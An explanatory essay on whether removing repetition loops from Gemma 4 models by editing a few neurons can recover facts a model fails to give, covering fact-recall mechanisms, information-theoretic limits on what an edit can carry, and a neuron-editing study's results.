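# Can removing a faulty behaviour from a language model's weights make up for knowledge the model lacks?

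## Two reasons a model fails, and how a model stores and states a fact

A large language model is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Everything the model has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. This includes grammar, facts such as the capital of Peru, and faulty behaviours. A weight edit changes chosen weights directly, without ordinary training.

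A model gets a fact wrong for one of two broad reasons. Either its weights hold the right answer but something stops the model from giving it, or its weights don't hold the answer. Removing a faulty behaviour might help in the first case, but it is hard to see how it could help in the second. The two cases can look much the same in the model's output, as a list of constellations illustrates.

Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, studied Gemma 4, a family of models whose weights Google has released. The smallest, E2B, has 2.3 billion effective parameters out of 5 billion in total, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). One of their prompts read: "List all 88 modern IAU constellations alphabetically. Just the Latin names." This request has one right answer, because the International Astronomical Union (IAU) agreed on its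 list of 88 in 1922 and still recognises it, according to the IAU's *The Constellations*.

E2B's first 47 entries were mostly correct, ending with Virgo. The remaining 41 entries, from 48 to 88, were all Volans, though they were still numbered correctly.

The list broke down near the end of the alphabet. In Swinburne University's alphabetical list, Virgo is number 86, Volans 87 and Vulpecula 88. If E2B kept to alphabetical order, as the step from Virgo to Volans suggests, it had already skipped at least 39 names when it reached Virgo, and it had 41 numbered lines left to fill with only two names. In that case, every omission except Vulpecula came before the repetition started, so it is much less obvious that the repetition caused the other omissions.

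Suppose someone stops the repetition by editing the weights. The model might then list more of the constellations it skipped, which would suggest that it could already produce those names and the loop had prevented it. It might instead write Vulpecula, or nothing, and end the list at 48 or 49 entries. That answer would be tidier but hardly longer, and it would suggest that this request had failed to bring up the other names, though a different question might still do so. Or the model might continue to 88 entries by inventing constellations, as one would expect if it had no more correct names to give.

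One edited version of E2B, which Lazaridis and colleagues tried but did not select, produced invented constellation names. Some entries around line 70 began "Volans Australis Septentrionalis Meridionalis Minor".

### Three causes of a wrong answer

Each of these outcomes suggests a different cause. A *blocked ability* is an ability the model has but cannot show because another behaviour interrupts it. A *recall failure* is a wrong answer about a fact that tests show the weights contain. *Missing knowledge* is information the weights do not contain in any usable form.

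Blocked abilities and recall failures are easy to confuse because the model has the information in both cases. A blocked ability is caused by a behaviour that can be removed, such as a loop or a habit of declining to answer. In a recall failure, no such behaviour gets in the way, but the model still doesn't retrieve the fact when asked.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club to illustrate the problem. The answer is Oasis. A model that gets this wrong may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it in only one direction, so that it can answer where Oasis first played but not who first played at the Boardwalk. Researchers call the second pattern the reversal curse.

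A benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, gives both models the same zero. Similarly, a marker who counts distinct correct constellation names would give E2B at most 48 out of 88. A model could earn 48 because it has stored all 88 names but falls into a loop, because it has stored them all but recalls only some when asked for a list, or because it never stored the other 40. These failures need different repairs. Calderon and colleagues recommend changes to pretraining (a larger model, or more data) where the fact is absent, and changes to later training where the fact is stored but the model can't retrieve it.

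Separating these cases requires asking about the same fact several times. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as stored if the model can supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. They use two such tasks, and the model has to answer correctly more than half the time on at least one of them. They count the fact as known only if the model answers correctly more than half the time on each of four ordinary questions, which vary the wording and ask in both directions. Short questions leave little room for a repetition loop to form, so this test is better at telling stored facts from absent ones than at finding blocked abilities.

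A single answer can also have more than one cause. The loop may have caused E2B to omit one name, Vulpecula, but not the others. The outcomes above are only clues to the cause, because a model can stop early when it has no more names stored, and it can invent a name even when it has the right one stored.

### Inside the model

Gemma 4 models are transformers, the design behind most current language models. *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the dimensions of a small transformer, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which are a useful guide to scale.

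The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 1,536 numbers, which passes through 28 layers. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to the vector. After any layer, the vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is called the *residual stream*, and every position in the text has its own.

Each layer makes two additions. *Attention* brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer does this to the vector $h$:

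$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

where the attention term also depends on the vectors at earlier positions. After the last layer the model compares the vector at the final position with a vector for each of the 151,936 tokens in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, the *logit*, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

About three quarters of this model's 1.54 billion weights belong to its MLPs, which contain 8,960 neurons in each layer and 250,880 in total. A neuron has a reading side and a writing side. On the reading side it compares the incoming vector $x$ with weights of its own and produces one number, its activation $a_i(x)$. On the writing side it multiplies a fixed vector $d_i$ by that number and adds the result to the residual stream:

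$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is column $i$ of the *down-projection matrix* and is the same for every prompt. Only the activation changes, so a neuron always adds to the stream along the same line, in varying amounts. A single column is a convenient target because changing it alters the neuron's contribution on every prompt that activates it and leaves the rest of the matrix unchanged.

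### One fact, from subject to answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by" with the correct answer, "Apple". Their paper, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used about 1,200 prompts for each model.

Recall starts at the last token of the subject, "Beats Music", where the early MLP layers add associations to the residual stream, many of them irrelevant. Geva and colleagues identified these associations by passing the intermediate vector through the model's output step and checking which tokens scored highest. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's top tokens included Marvel, Avenger and Stark. In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject.

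Attention then carries the relation, "is owned by", to the final position of the prompt. A little later, attention at that position extracts from the subject the attribute that fits the relation, which moves the output towards "Apple".

Geva and colleagues found evidence for this order by blocking attention at different layers. When they stopped the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words of the prompt reduced the probability by 35% to 45%, and this drop occurred when they blocked earlier layers.

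When a name spans several tokens, the model has to combine them before it can recall a fact about the name. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised example in which a model recalls that Michael Jordan played basketball. Attention first brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", an MLP there recalls the sport, and attention carries the result to the end of the prompt.

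This account suggests where each of the three causes might act, though that is an inference. If knowledge is missing, the early layers have no "Apple" to add to "Beats Music". In a recall failure, the association is in the weights, but the prompt's wording does not activate it or attention does not extract it. If an ability is blocked, the fact may pass through every step, but another component adds a stronger competing signal to the same stream. Geva and colleagues studied only prompts that the models answered correctly, and they saw the extraction step in about 70% of those, so their account covers only successful recall and does not fully explain it.

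In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found "relation heads", units of attention that respond to the relation and largely ignore the subject. Asked about someone's mother tongue, such a head would raise the scores of languages in general. The paper uses these heads to explain why wrong answers of the right type appear among a model's top candidates. A model that lacks a fact may therefore still favour answers of the right type. Preliminary results in the paper suggest that the heads ignore the subject less completely in larger models.

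The three-step account became standard, and *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a version of it the canonical picture. The account suggests that each fact is stored in one particular place in the model. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) gives good reason to doubt this.

They worked with prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", where the answer is "German". In selected layers, they replaced the model's vectors for Merkel with its vectors for Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", those layers were not needed. They repeated this to search for a path, meaning a set of layers from which none could be removed without losing the answer. Across 2,000 prompts for each model, the average path had about six steps in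 LLaMA 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the token's starting vector as a step. Many paths skipped layers, and about 80% of the facts had a second, deeper path that also gave the right answer.

Hochman and colleagues do not know whether models normally use these second paths or whether the paths are left over from training. Either way, a fact seems to depend on several layers, and a model that loses one path may still keep the fact.

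### Circuits, and four ways to change one

A *circuit* is the part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour, and consists of specific attention heads, neurons and the connections between them. A *behavioural circuit* is a circuit that causes a recognisable behaviour, such as repeating or declining to answer.

If two sets of components can each do the same job, neither is clearly *the* circuit for it, and disabling one may have no effect because the other takes over. Lazaridis and colleagues report that their edits reduce repetition, and they rightly do not claim to have found a complete or unique loop circuit.

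The simplest edits to a neuron multiply its column $d_i$ by some number $\alpha$. The reading side is unchanged, so the neuron responds to a given input as before but writes something different. *Zeroing* sets $\alpha = 0$, so the neuron writes nothing. *Scaling* uses a positive $\alpha$, which weakens the neuron's push if it is below 1 and strengthens it if it is above 1. *Sign inversion* uses a negative $\alpha$, so that, for example, a neuron that used to push the output towards a repeated word now pushes away from it. This is stronger than zeroing, which removes one push but leaves any others that could produce the same result. The edit that Lazaridis and colleagues selected for E2B multiplies one column by −0.8 and another, in a later layer, by 3.

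A *rank-one change* acts on the matrix as a whole. The editor chooses two vectors, $u$ and $v$, and adds their product to the matrix:

$$W' = W + u v^{\top}$$

For any input $z$, the matrix's output now contains an extra term $u\,(v \cdot z)$, which is the direction $u$ scaled by how well $z$ matches $v$. The fact-editing method ROME uses a change of this form to replace one fact with another, as Koltcov and colleagues note in passing.

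Multiplying a column $d_i$ by $\alpha$ is also a rank-one change, with $u = (\alpha - 1)\,d_i$ and $v$ picking out neuron $i$. The important difference from ROME is the source of $u$. In zeroing, scaling and inversion, $u$ is a multiple of a vector the model already had. In ROME, the editor computes $u$ to produce a particular answer, and so must know that answer beforehand.

A *removal edit* is a weight edit that zeroes, weakens or inverts components to stop an unwanted behaviour. An *insertion edit* is a weight edit computed to make the model state a specific fact the editor supplies. Amplifying a neuron fits neither definition well, since it removes nothing and supplies no new fact, but in E2B it served the same purpose as the inversion alongside it.

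### What would count as success

The question is then whether a removal edit can raise the number of facts that a model gets right, and if so, when.

Counting loops cannot show whether an edit makes up for missing knowledge. A model that has stopped looping might end its list at Volans, or go on to name forty real constellations or forty imaginary ones. Lazaridis and colleagues tested their E2B edit on new random seeds and on prompts they had not used to choose it, with the model answering directly, without written reasoning first. Loops fell from six in 48 runs to none, but the average number of distinct list items also fell, by 0.38.

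The edit has to increase the net number of facts the model gets right. The gain should also appear in a *held-out test*, one whose prompts, seeds or questions weren't used to choose the edit. Otherwise, someone who tries enough variants will eventually find one that does well on the original test by chance.

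## The theoretical argument: how much information an edit can carry

Suppose a model gives the wrong date of birth for a minor politician. An editor zeroes three of its neurons, and the model now gives the right date. The date could have come from the original weights, from the prompt, from the edit or from a lucky guess. If the editor chose the neurons without access to the date, the date can't have come from the edit.

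In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A model's answer depends on its weights, the prompt and the random numbers that pick each token, and on nothing else.
2. The weights of an edited model depend on the original weights and the edit.
3. The editor had no access to the fact, except through whatever the original weights or the prompt contained.
4. The edit therefore adds no information about the fact.
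5. If the edited model gets such facts right more often than guessing would explain, the information was already in the weights or the prompt.

In symbols, let $F$ be the fact, $W$ the original weights, $X$ the prompt, $E$ the edit and $A$ the answer. The mutual information $I(F;A)$ measures how much a person's uncertainty about $F$ shrinks on learning $A$. Then

$$I(F;A) \le I(F;W,X,E) = I(F;W,X) + I(F;E \mid W,X)$$

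The last term is how much the edit reveals about the fact to someone who already has the original weights and the prompt. It is zero if the editor had no access to the fact. The inequality is the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Applying it to removal edits is an inference, not a published theorem. Lazaridis and colleagues state the same conclusion without deriving it, writing that "suppressing repetition cannot supply a missing fact".

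We can check the third step by supposing that the politician was born a day later and that nothing in the weights or the prompt reflected this. An editor working from a repetition score would have picked the same three neurons. The edited model would then give the same date in both cases and be wrong in at least one.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) use similar reasoning in *Physics of Language Models* to explain why they measure storage with randomly generated facts. A designer could build any fixed list of facts into a model's structure without using any trainable weights. Measuring how much the weights store therefore only makes sense for facts that could have been different.

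### Counting the bits in an edit

Choosing between two equally likely options takes one bit of information, and choosing among $n$ equally likely options takes $\log_2 n$ bits. A century has about 36,525 days, so specifying one date within it takes about 15 bits.

The edit that Lazaridis and colleagues selected for E4B, a larger sibling of E2B, zeroes three of the model's 430,080 MLP neurons. Since zeroing leaves no further values to set, the edit consists entirely of the choice of neurons:

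$$\log_2 \binom{430{,}080}{3} \approx 54 \text{ bits}$$

Three dates take about 45 bits and four take about 61, so the choice could encode three dates at most. To reach even that limit, an editor who knew the dates would need a code that assigned a set of three neurons to every combination of dates, and the model would need some way to decode it. The choice was also narrower than this calculation assumes, because all three neurons lie in the same layer, which the researchers had singled out first.

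The researchers ranked neurons by their effect on the probability of the repeated token, then tested the candidates for loops and for damage to benchmark scores. A repetition score doesn't depend on anyone's date of birth, so the edit carried no information about dates of birth, although it could have carried up to 54 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li publish a counting rule of the same kind for whole models. If each of $N$ facts has $T$ equally likely values, a model that can learn any such set perfectly needs at least $T^N$ possible settings of its weights. Writing $|\mathcal{W}|$ for the number of settings, this gives

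$$\log_2 |\mathcal{W}| \ge N \log_2 T$$

Counting possible edits instead of possible settings gives the limit of three dates.

That limit applies to the facts an edit can supply, not to the number of answers it can improve. If a model has stored a thousand dates but a loop prevents it from listing them, an edit that removes the loop could let it list all thousand, even if the edit contains no information about any date.

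In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised the score of a Qwen2.5 model with about 7 billion weights from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by training just 13 numbers. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training favours the ones that earn a reward. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is enough room for 13 dates. The researchers suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers. The size of the gain is uncertain, because a table in the same paper lists a score of 88.2% for the untrained model, a figure taken from other researchers.

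*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes a popular argument that reinforcement learning gives a model so few bits of information that it can only bring out behaviours the model already has. That argument is similar to the one about edits but weaker, because reinforcement learning still adds some information. The argument about edits depends on how the editor chose the change, regardless of its size.

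### Why size alone doesn't decide

An edit of 131,072 weights would change about 0.016% of a model with 0.8 billion. An AI agent changed about that share of a small Qwen model in an experiment that Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, summarise. If each weight is a sixteen-bit number, the edit has room for

$$131{,}072 \times 16 = 2{,}097{,}152 \text{ bits}$$

or some 138,000 dates. By size alone, it could contain every date of birth in a large biographical dictionary.

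Whether an edit contains missing facts, such as dates, depends on where the new weight values came from. If an editor multiplies the old values by −1 because this stops the model from looping, the edit contains no dates, however many weights it changes. If someone trains the same weights on a dictionary of dates, those weights might hold thousands. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* makes the related point that it seems wasteful to use a terabit of weights to represent what a model learned from a megabit of training data.

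A larger edit doesn't necessarily help more, either. Hu and colleagues had an agent search three times for an edit that would improve the same small model at maths. One edit changed 1,023 weights and raised accuracy on held-out problems by 29.45 percentage points, while another changed over a million weights in the same matrix and raised it by only 5 points.

### How much a weight can hold

Trained models store far less than the ceiling of sixteen bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated how much they store by training models from scratch on invented biographies. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender, which together held about 48 bits of information. They measured how well each model predicted these details and used the results to calculate how many bits its weights must hold. Models with between 1 million and 500 million weights peaked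 at about 2 bits per weight, and none exceeded 2.3. Reaching 2 bits took about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and with 100 exposures the peak fell to about 1 bit.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings of tokens, which have no patterns to learn, so any improvement in prediction had to come from memory. They note that this is a lower bound, because training may not find the best way to use the weights. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the added capacity went unused.

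At 2 to 3.6 bits per weight, the 131,072-weight edit could hold between 17,000 and 31,000 dates. The bits-per-weight figures come from whole models, but *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured LoRA adapters, which are closer to an edit. A LoRA adapter is a small set of trained weights that modifies a model whose own weights stay fixed. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, an adapter stored 2.00 bits per weight, again a lower bound.

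Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that such estimates may be much too low. They trained one-layer transformers on sets of up to 49,920 random facts and searched for the smallest model that could memorise each set completely. The vector length the model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They attribute the earlier, lower estimates to shorter training and less careful tuning.

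Their result may not conflict with a fixed number of bits per weight, because the headline comparison leaves out the embedding table. That table holds a trained vector for every name, and in their experiments the number of names grew with the number of facts. If the two grow in proportion, $N$ random facts contain on the order of $N \log N$ bits, and a table of about $N$ vectors, each with a length proportional to $\log N$, grows at the same rate. Storage per weight could therefore still be roughly constant if every weight is counted.

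The argument about removal edits doesn't depend on which capacity estimate is right. A higher capacity would let an edit hold more facts, but the editor would still need to have those facts to put them in.

### Right answers to facts the model never stored

A model can work out some answers instead of recalling them. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues give the example of $2^{100}$. A model that gives all 31 digits correctly may have memorised them or done the multiplication. Facts about the world can also follow from one another. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, a person's employer determines the city they work in, so a model that has stored the employer and the location of its headquarters need not store the city separately. Basareh and colleagues found that transformers needed less room to store facts with such regularities.

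An edit that stops a model from breaking off its reasoning could therefore produce a correct answer that the model had never stored in that form. This is consistent with the argument, because what the model needed to work out the answer was already in the weights. But it means a question can seem to test for missing knowledge when it doesn't. Arbitrary facts make more reliable tests, because nobody can work out the name Vulpecula from the names of the other 87 constellations.

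Scored trials are a more serious problem, because they can give the editor access to the answers. An editor who tries an edit, sees the score and tries again learns something from each score. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues say that $k$ right-or-wrong rewards carry at most $k$ bits of useful information, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives a figure of roughly 1 bit per episode of reinforcement learning.

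Marking a guess right or wrong usually reveals far less about the answer when the question is an open one about a date. A wrong guess eliminates only one of the 36,525 days in a century, while a correct guess reveals all 15 bits at once. On average, marking a random guess reveals about 0.0005 bits. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a single label can remove many bits of uncertainty. A yes-or-no label can do this only when it is surprising, and it provides at most one bit on average. On a question with four options, marking a random guess provides about 0.8 of the 2 bits needed, so an editor can learn the answer key quickly.

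Even an editor who sees only total scores can benefit from this leak. Twenty edited models that can only guess on 100 four-option questions should each get about 25 right, but if their guesses are independent, the best of the twenty should get about 33. Choosing that model puts at most $\log_2 20$ (about 4.3) bits of information about the answer key into the edit. On 100 held-out questions, the model should again get about 25 right.

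An AI agent that edits weights may not need the marks. The editor in Hu and colleagues' experiments was GPT-6 Astra, which was far more capable than the models it edited and could compute almost any change to their internal layers. It might already know a fact that the smaller model lacks. The third step of the argument can therefore fail for an editor like this, and the only way to find out whether it did is to examine the edit.

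Lucky guesses matter most when an edit makes a model more willing to answer. If a model used to decline 100 four-option questions and now guesses at all of them, it will get about 25 right without knowing anything new. Guessing can also work on open questions, because some answers are much more common than others. A model that answers "English" whenever it is asked for someone's mother tongue will often be right. A fair test compares the edited model with one that knows which answers are usual for the question but knows nothing about the person.

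The number of bits in an edit doesn't show how much apparently missing knowledge is already in a model's weights, such as how many of the 40 constellation names that E2B failed to give are stored there. E2B has about 5 billion weights in total, so at 2 bits each it could hold about 10 billion bits. The full list of 88 names takes fewer than 10,000 bits as plain text, so the model has ample room for it, but it may have seen some names too rarely to store them. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven eighths of the training text was junk, models stored about 20 times less information from useful facts that they saw 100 times.

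## Removing repetition loops from the Gemma 4 models

Repetition loops are a good test of whether removing a faulty behaviour can bring back answers a model already has, because someone can trace a loop without knowing those answers. Lazaridis and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI tried to remove loops from E2B, E4B, 26B and 31B, four of the five Gemma 4 models Google DeepMind has released.

They found two kinds of loop. In a *tight loop*, the model keeps writing the same short phrase. For example, 31B could get stuck on "S1E6: The Detail ... no." when listing the episodes of *The Wire*. In a *soft loop*, the model keeps the list format but repeats the same entry line after line, as E2B did with Volans. Both are *fast-commit loops*, in which the model locks onto a repeated phrase or list entry and continues to the length limit.

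### The prompts and the loop detector

The study's eight prompts were all requests for lists: the 88 constellations, the episodes of *Firefly*, the episodes of *The Wire*, the 151 original Pokémon, the Marvel films of 2008 to 2023, the US presidents, the noble gases, and the member states of the European Union with the year each joined.

Each version of a model answered every prompt 16 times, using eight random seeds in each of two modes, for a total of 128 answers. With thinking on, a Gemma model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and with thinking off it answers directly. The researchers cut off every answer at 1,536 tokens.

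The four unedited models looped in 51 of their 512 answers, and all 51 came from three prompts: the constellations, *Firefly* and *The Wire*. The effect of thinking varied. On *The Wire*, 31B looped in five of eight runs with thinking and in none without it. On *Firefly*, E4B looped in four of eight runs with thinking and in seven of eight without it.

To count loops, the researchers wrote a program that flags two kinds. It flags a tight loop if an answer ends with a sequence of 5 to 40 tokens that occurs at least three times in a row. It flags a soft loop if at least four consecutive lines have the same content, ignoring list numbers, capitals and spacing. People who did not know the program's results then judged 81 of the outputs. About 88% of the outputs the program flagged really were loops (a precision of 0.878), and it caught about 82% of the real loops (a recall of 0.818).

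Some of the program's mistakes affect the results for 31B. In longer runs, it flagged eight answers from the unedited model that were complete lists of the 88 constellations. While checking its list, the model had written that no names began with W, X, Y or Z, and the program counted the four "(none)" entries as a soft loop. At the shorter length, the program reported five constellation loops for the unedited 31B with thinking. Some of those may be false alarms of the same kind, in which case the edit removed fewer real loops than the counts suggest.

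### From a repeated word to a neuron

Hiraoka and Inui had already stopped loops by switching off neurons. In *Repetition Neurons* (2024), they describe how Gemma-2B, an older Google model, got stuck repeating "The driveway?" after a list of similar phrases. When they switched off the 600 neurons most closely associated with repetition, the model wrote natural sentences instead. They took this to mean that some of the neurons copy the phrase's template while others copy the word "driveway". A similar split would be consistent with E2B's soft loop, in which the numbering stayed correct but the names did not.

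Hiraoka and Inui changed the neurons' activations while the model was running. Lazaridis and colleagues wanted to change the weights permanently, so that anyone could use the edited model in place of the original. They searched for a suitable edit in three steps.

To find promising layers, they first recorded one looping answer from each model. They then set the output of each layer's attention or MLP to zero, one at a time, and measured the effect on the repeated token's probability. In the E2B recording, the next token was "Scor", the start of *Scorpius*, with a probability of 0.99997. Zeroing the MLP in layer 13 reduced this to 0.017, zeroing the attention in layer 14 reduced it to almost nothing, and zeroing the MLP in layer 15 reduced it to 0.002.

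In the second step, they gave each neuron in a candidate layer a score:

$$\Delta_n = -\sum_p a_n(p)\,\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(t \mid x_{\le p})}{\partial a_n(p)}$$

Here $t$ is the repeated token and $a_n(p)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ at position $p$. The derivative measures how quickly the log-probability of $t$ changes with the activation. Switching the neuron off at position $p$ would change its activation by $-a_n(p)$, so each term estimates the resulting change in the log-probability.

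If a neuron has an activation of 2 and the derivative is 0.1, its term is −0.2, so silencing it would multiply the probability of the repeated token by about 0.82. Neurons with a negative total score promote the loop and are candidates for zeroing or inversion, while those with a positive score work against it and are candidates for amplification.

The score is only an estimate, because it assumes that the derivative stays the same as the activation falls to zero. It also covers only one token at a time, while a loop develops over a whole answer. In the third step, the researchers therefore made the edits and had the models write complete answers. They chose the edits that left the fewest loops and, among those, preferred the ones that lowered benchmark scores the least.

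For E2B, the third step led to a different layer from the first. Zeroing loop-promoting neurons in layer 15, where "Scor" gets much of its probability, only made the model settle on another constellation. The researchers tried every layer from 8 to 20, and layer 10 was the only one where editing a few neurons reliably stopped the loop without hurting benchmark scores.

Zeroing the most important neuron there, number 3513, changed the probability of "Scor" by less than 0.0001 in the single-token test. The researchers think its small effect adds up over hundreds of tokens. They compare the mismatch between the neuron's importance and its test result to a finding by Hase and colleagues (2023) that the layer where a fact appears to be stored isn't necessarily the best one to edit.

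### A different edit for each model

In E2B, zeroing three loop-promoting neurons in layer 10 reduced the loops from 13 to four. The four runs that still looped repeated different constellations, which suggests that other neurons in the layer could keep the loop going. Inverting neuron 3513 alone removed all 13 loops but lowered the score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, by 2.6 percentage points. The selected edit inverts the same neuron a little less strongly and triples the output of neuron 3838 in layer 12. It also removed every loop, and the largest drop on any valid benchmark was 0.74 points.

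Zeroing three neurons in layer 18 was enough for E4B. In 31B, the selected edit zeroes 1,062 neurons in layer 36, about 0.08% of the neurons in the model's MLPs.

The search in 31B also gave some evidence that loops do not all share a cause. With thinking on, the unedited model looped in 13 of 64 runs. Zeroing neurons that ranked highly on both *Firefly* and *The Wire* left nine to 11 loops, while zeroing the top 1,000 for *Firefly* together with the top 100 for *The Wire* removed all 13. The two prompts led to different repeated phrases, often "The Message" for *Firefly* and "The Detail" for *The Wire*, and the neurons behind them overlapped only partly. The successful edit therefore depended on neurons specific to each list, so it is less likely to help with a list that was not used in the search.

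The 26B model has a different structure, a *mixture of experts*. Each layer contains one shared MLP that handles every token and 128 smaller MLPs called experts. A router chooses eight experts for each token. Zeroing 100 neurons in the shared MLP lowered the model's score on the GSM8K maths problems by 34 points, so the researchers turned to the expert MLPs instead.

They compared how often the router chose each expert before and during a loop. In one recording of a loop on *The Wire*, the router's use of three experts rose from under 6% of tokens before the loop to over 60% inside it. The edit they selected disables these three experts out of 3,840. With thinking on, it ended all five loops on *The Wire*, although loops on *Firefly* rose from one to two. Disabling five or ten experts worked no better.

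| Model | Selected edit | Loops before (of 128) | Loops after (of 128) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | One neuron inverted, one amplified | 13 | 0 |
| E4B | Three neurons zeroed | 14 | 2 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons zeroed | 14 | 1 |
| 26B | Three experts disabled | 10 | 3 |

The researchers checked for side effects with IFEval, GSM8K, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and two sets of school science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. They found no statistically detectable losses from the selected edits. But none of these benchmarks tests whether a model can write a long list from memory, so an edit could have made the models worse at that without lowering the scores.

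### New seeds, new wording and random edits

The loop counts in the table come from the same prompts and seeds that the researchers used to choose the edits. In the first version of their paper, they called such a grid of prompts and seeds "held-out". In the revision, they treat these counts as development results and add a separate held-out test.

For that test, they kept the edits unchanged and used eight new seeds and six new prompts. Four of the prompts reworded the requests for constellations, Pokémon and the episodes of the two series. The other two asked for all the US states and all the chemical elements, to check that the edits had not damaged other lists. The test shows whether an edit still works with new wording and new random choices, but it gives much less evidence about whether the edit prevents loops on other subjects.

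Across the four models, editing reduced loops from 46 to 12 in 384 answers, or by about 74%, compared with 88% on the original prompts and seeds. Most of the improvement came from E4B and 31B. Before editing, E4B looped in 18 of its 96 answers, E2B in six, and the two larger models in 22 combined. The two-neuron edit eliminated all six of E2B's loops.

The one-neuron edit to E2B did much worse. It had removed all 13 loops during development, but on the held-out test it reduced them only from six to four, ending five loops and causing three new ones. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The edited model's output also ended naturally in 81 of 96 runs, down from 90 before the edit.

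Any disturbance to a layer might stop loops, so the researchers compared each selected edit with five *matched random edits*, which applied the same operation to the same number of randomly chosen neurons or experts in the same layers. The selected edits differed most clearly from the random ones in E4B in both modes, in E2B without thinking and in 31B with thinking.

The selected edit did not clearly outperform the random ones in 26B, or in E2B with thinking on. The unedited E2B had no held-out loops with thinking on, so the edit had nothing to remove. The 26B result is more of a problem. The three experts were much more active inside the recorded loop, but the held-out test gives no good reason to think that disabling them works better than disabling three others in the same layers. Even where a selected edit did best, it was compared with only five random edits, and an edit no better than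 random would come first out of six about one time in six.

The neuron rankings were also unstable. When the researchers recorded six more loops for each model and repeated the analysis, the layer with the strongest effect never matched the one they had originally chosen. For E4B, the rankings from two loops on the same prompt had an average correlation of 0.056, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Their top 100 neurons overlapped by about 10% on average. For 31B, the correlation was 0.122 and the overlap was about 20%.

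An unstable ranking can still lead to a useful edit, because the researchers tested the candidate neurons on complete answers. But the ranking is much weaker evidence that the chosen neurons are *the* cause of looping. In the first version of the paper, the researchers called the loop mechanism "localized enough to be edited in isolation" and wrote that their method "transfers directly to other language models", although they had tried it only on Gemma models. In the revision, they use the rankings only to suggest candidates.

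They also corrected some of the figures. The first version gave the size of the 31B edit as 1,100 neurons, but 38 of those appeared in both lists. It also included scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with each answer limited to 16 tokens. Gemma 4 models tend to begin with an explanation, so the limit often cut them off before they gave an answer. The revision leaves MMLU out.

### Whether the lists improved

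On the held-out test, Lazaridis and colleagues counted distinct and duplicate entries, but they checked correctness against an answer key only for the 50 US states, not for the constellations, the Pokémon or the two television series. They had included the states prompt to detect damage to a list outside the original set, so it was a poor test of recovered knowledge.

They used these extra counts to check whether an edit cut answers short or made them worse, and wrote that the counts "are not expected to show that an edit adds missing knowledge". This is reasonable for missing knowledge, but it also means the study does not directly test whether the edits let the models state facts that the loops had blocked.

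The number of distinct entries gives only indirect evidence, because it includes invented names. Still, E2B's average fell slightly after the two-neuron edit, whereas it would have risen by five if each of the six runs that stopped looping had gained 40 new names and the other 42 runs without thinking had stayed the same. Some runs may have gained entries while others lost them. The one-neuron edit caused a larger drop, lowering the average over both modes from 50.38 to 45.79.

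On the prompts most likely to cause trouble, the 31B model finished only about three of 24 answers within 1,536 tokens, with or without the edit. Even a run that no longer looped could reach the limit before giving its list. In longer runs, the edited 31B completed the constellation list less often than the unedited model did.

The edits could still have increased the number of correct answers by replacing some invented names with real ones, without changing the number of distinct entries. To find out, someone would have to check the constellation and episode lists against an answer key.

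### Penalties for repetition

Developers can also discourage loops without changing any weights. A common method, the *repetition penalty*, lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. It divides positive scores by the penalty and multiplies negative scores by it, so a penalty of 1 has no effect.

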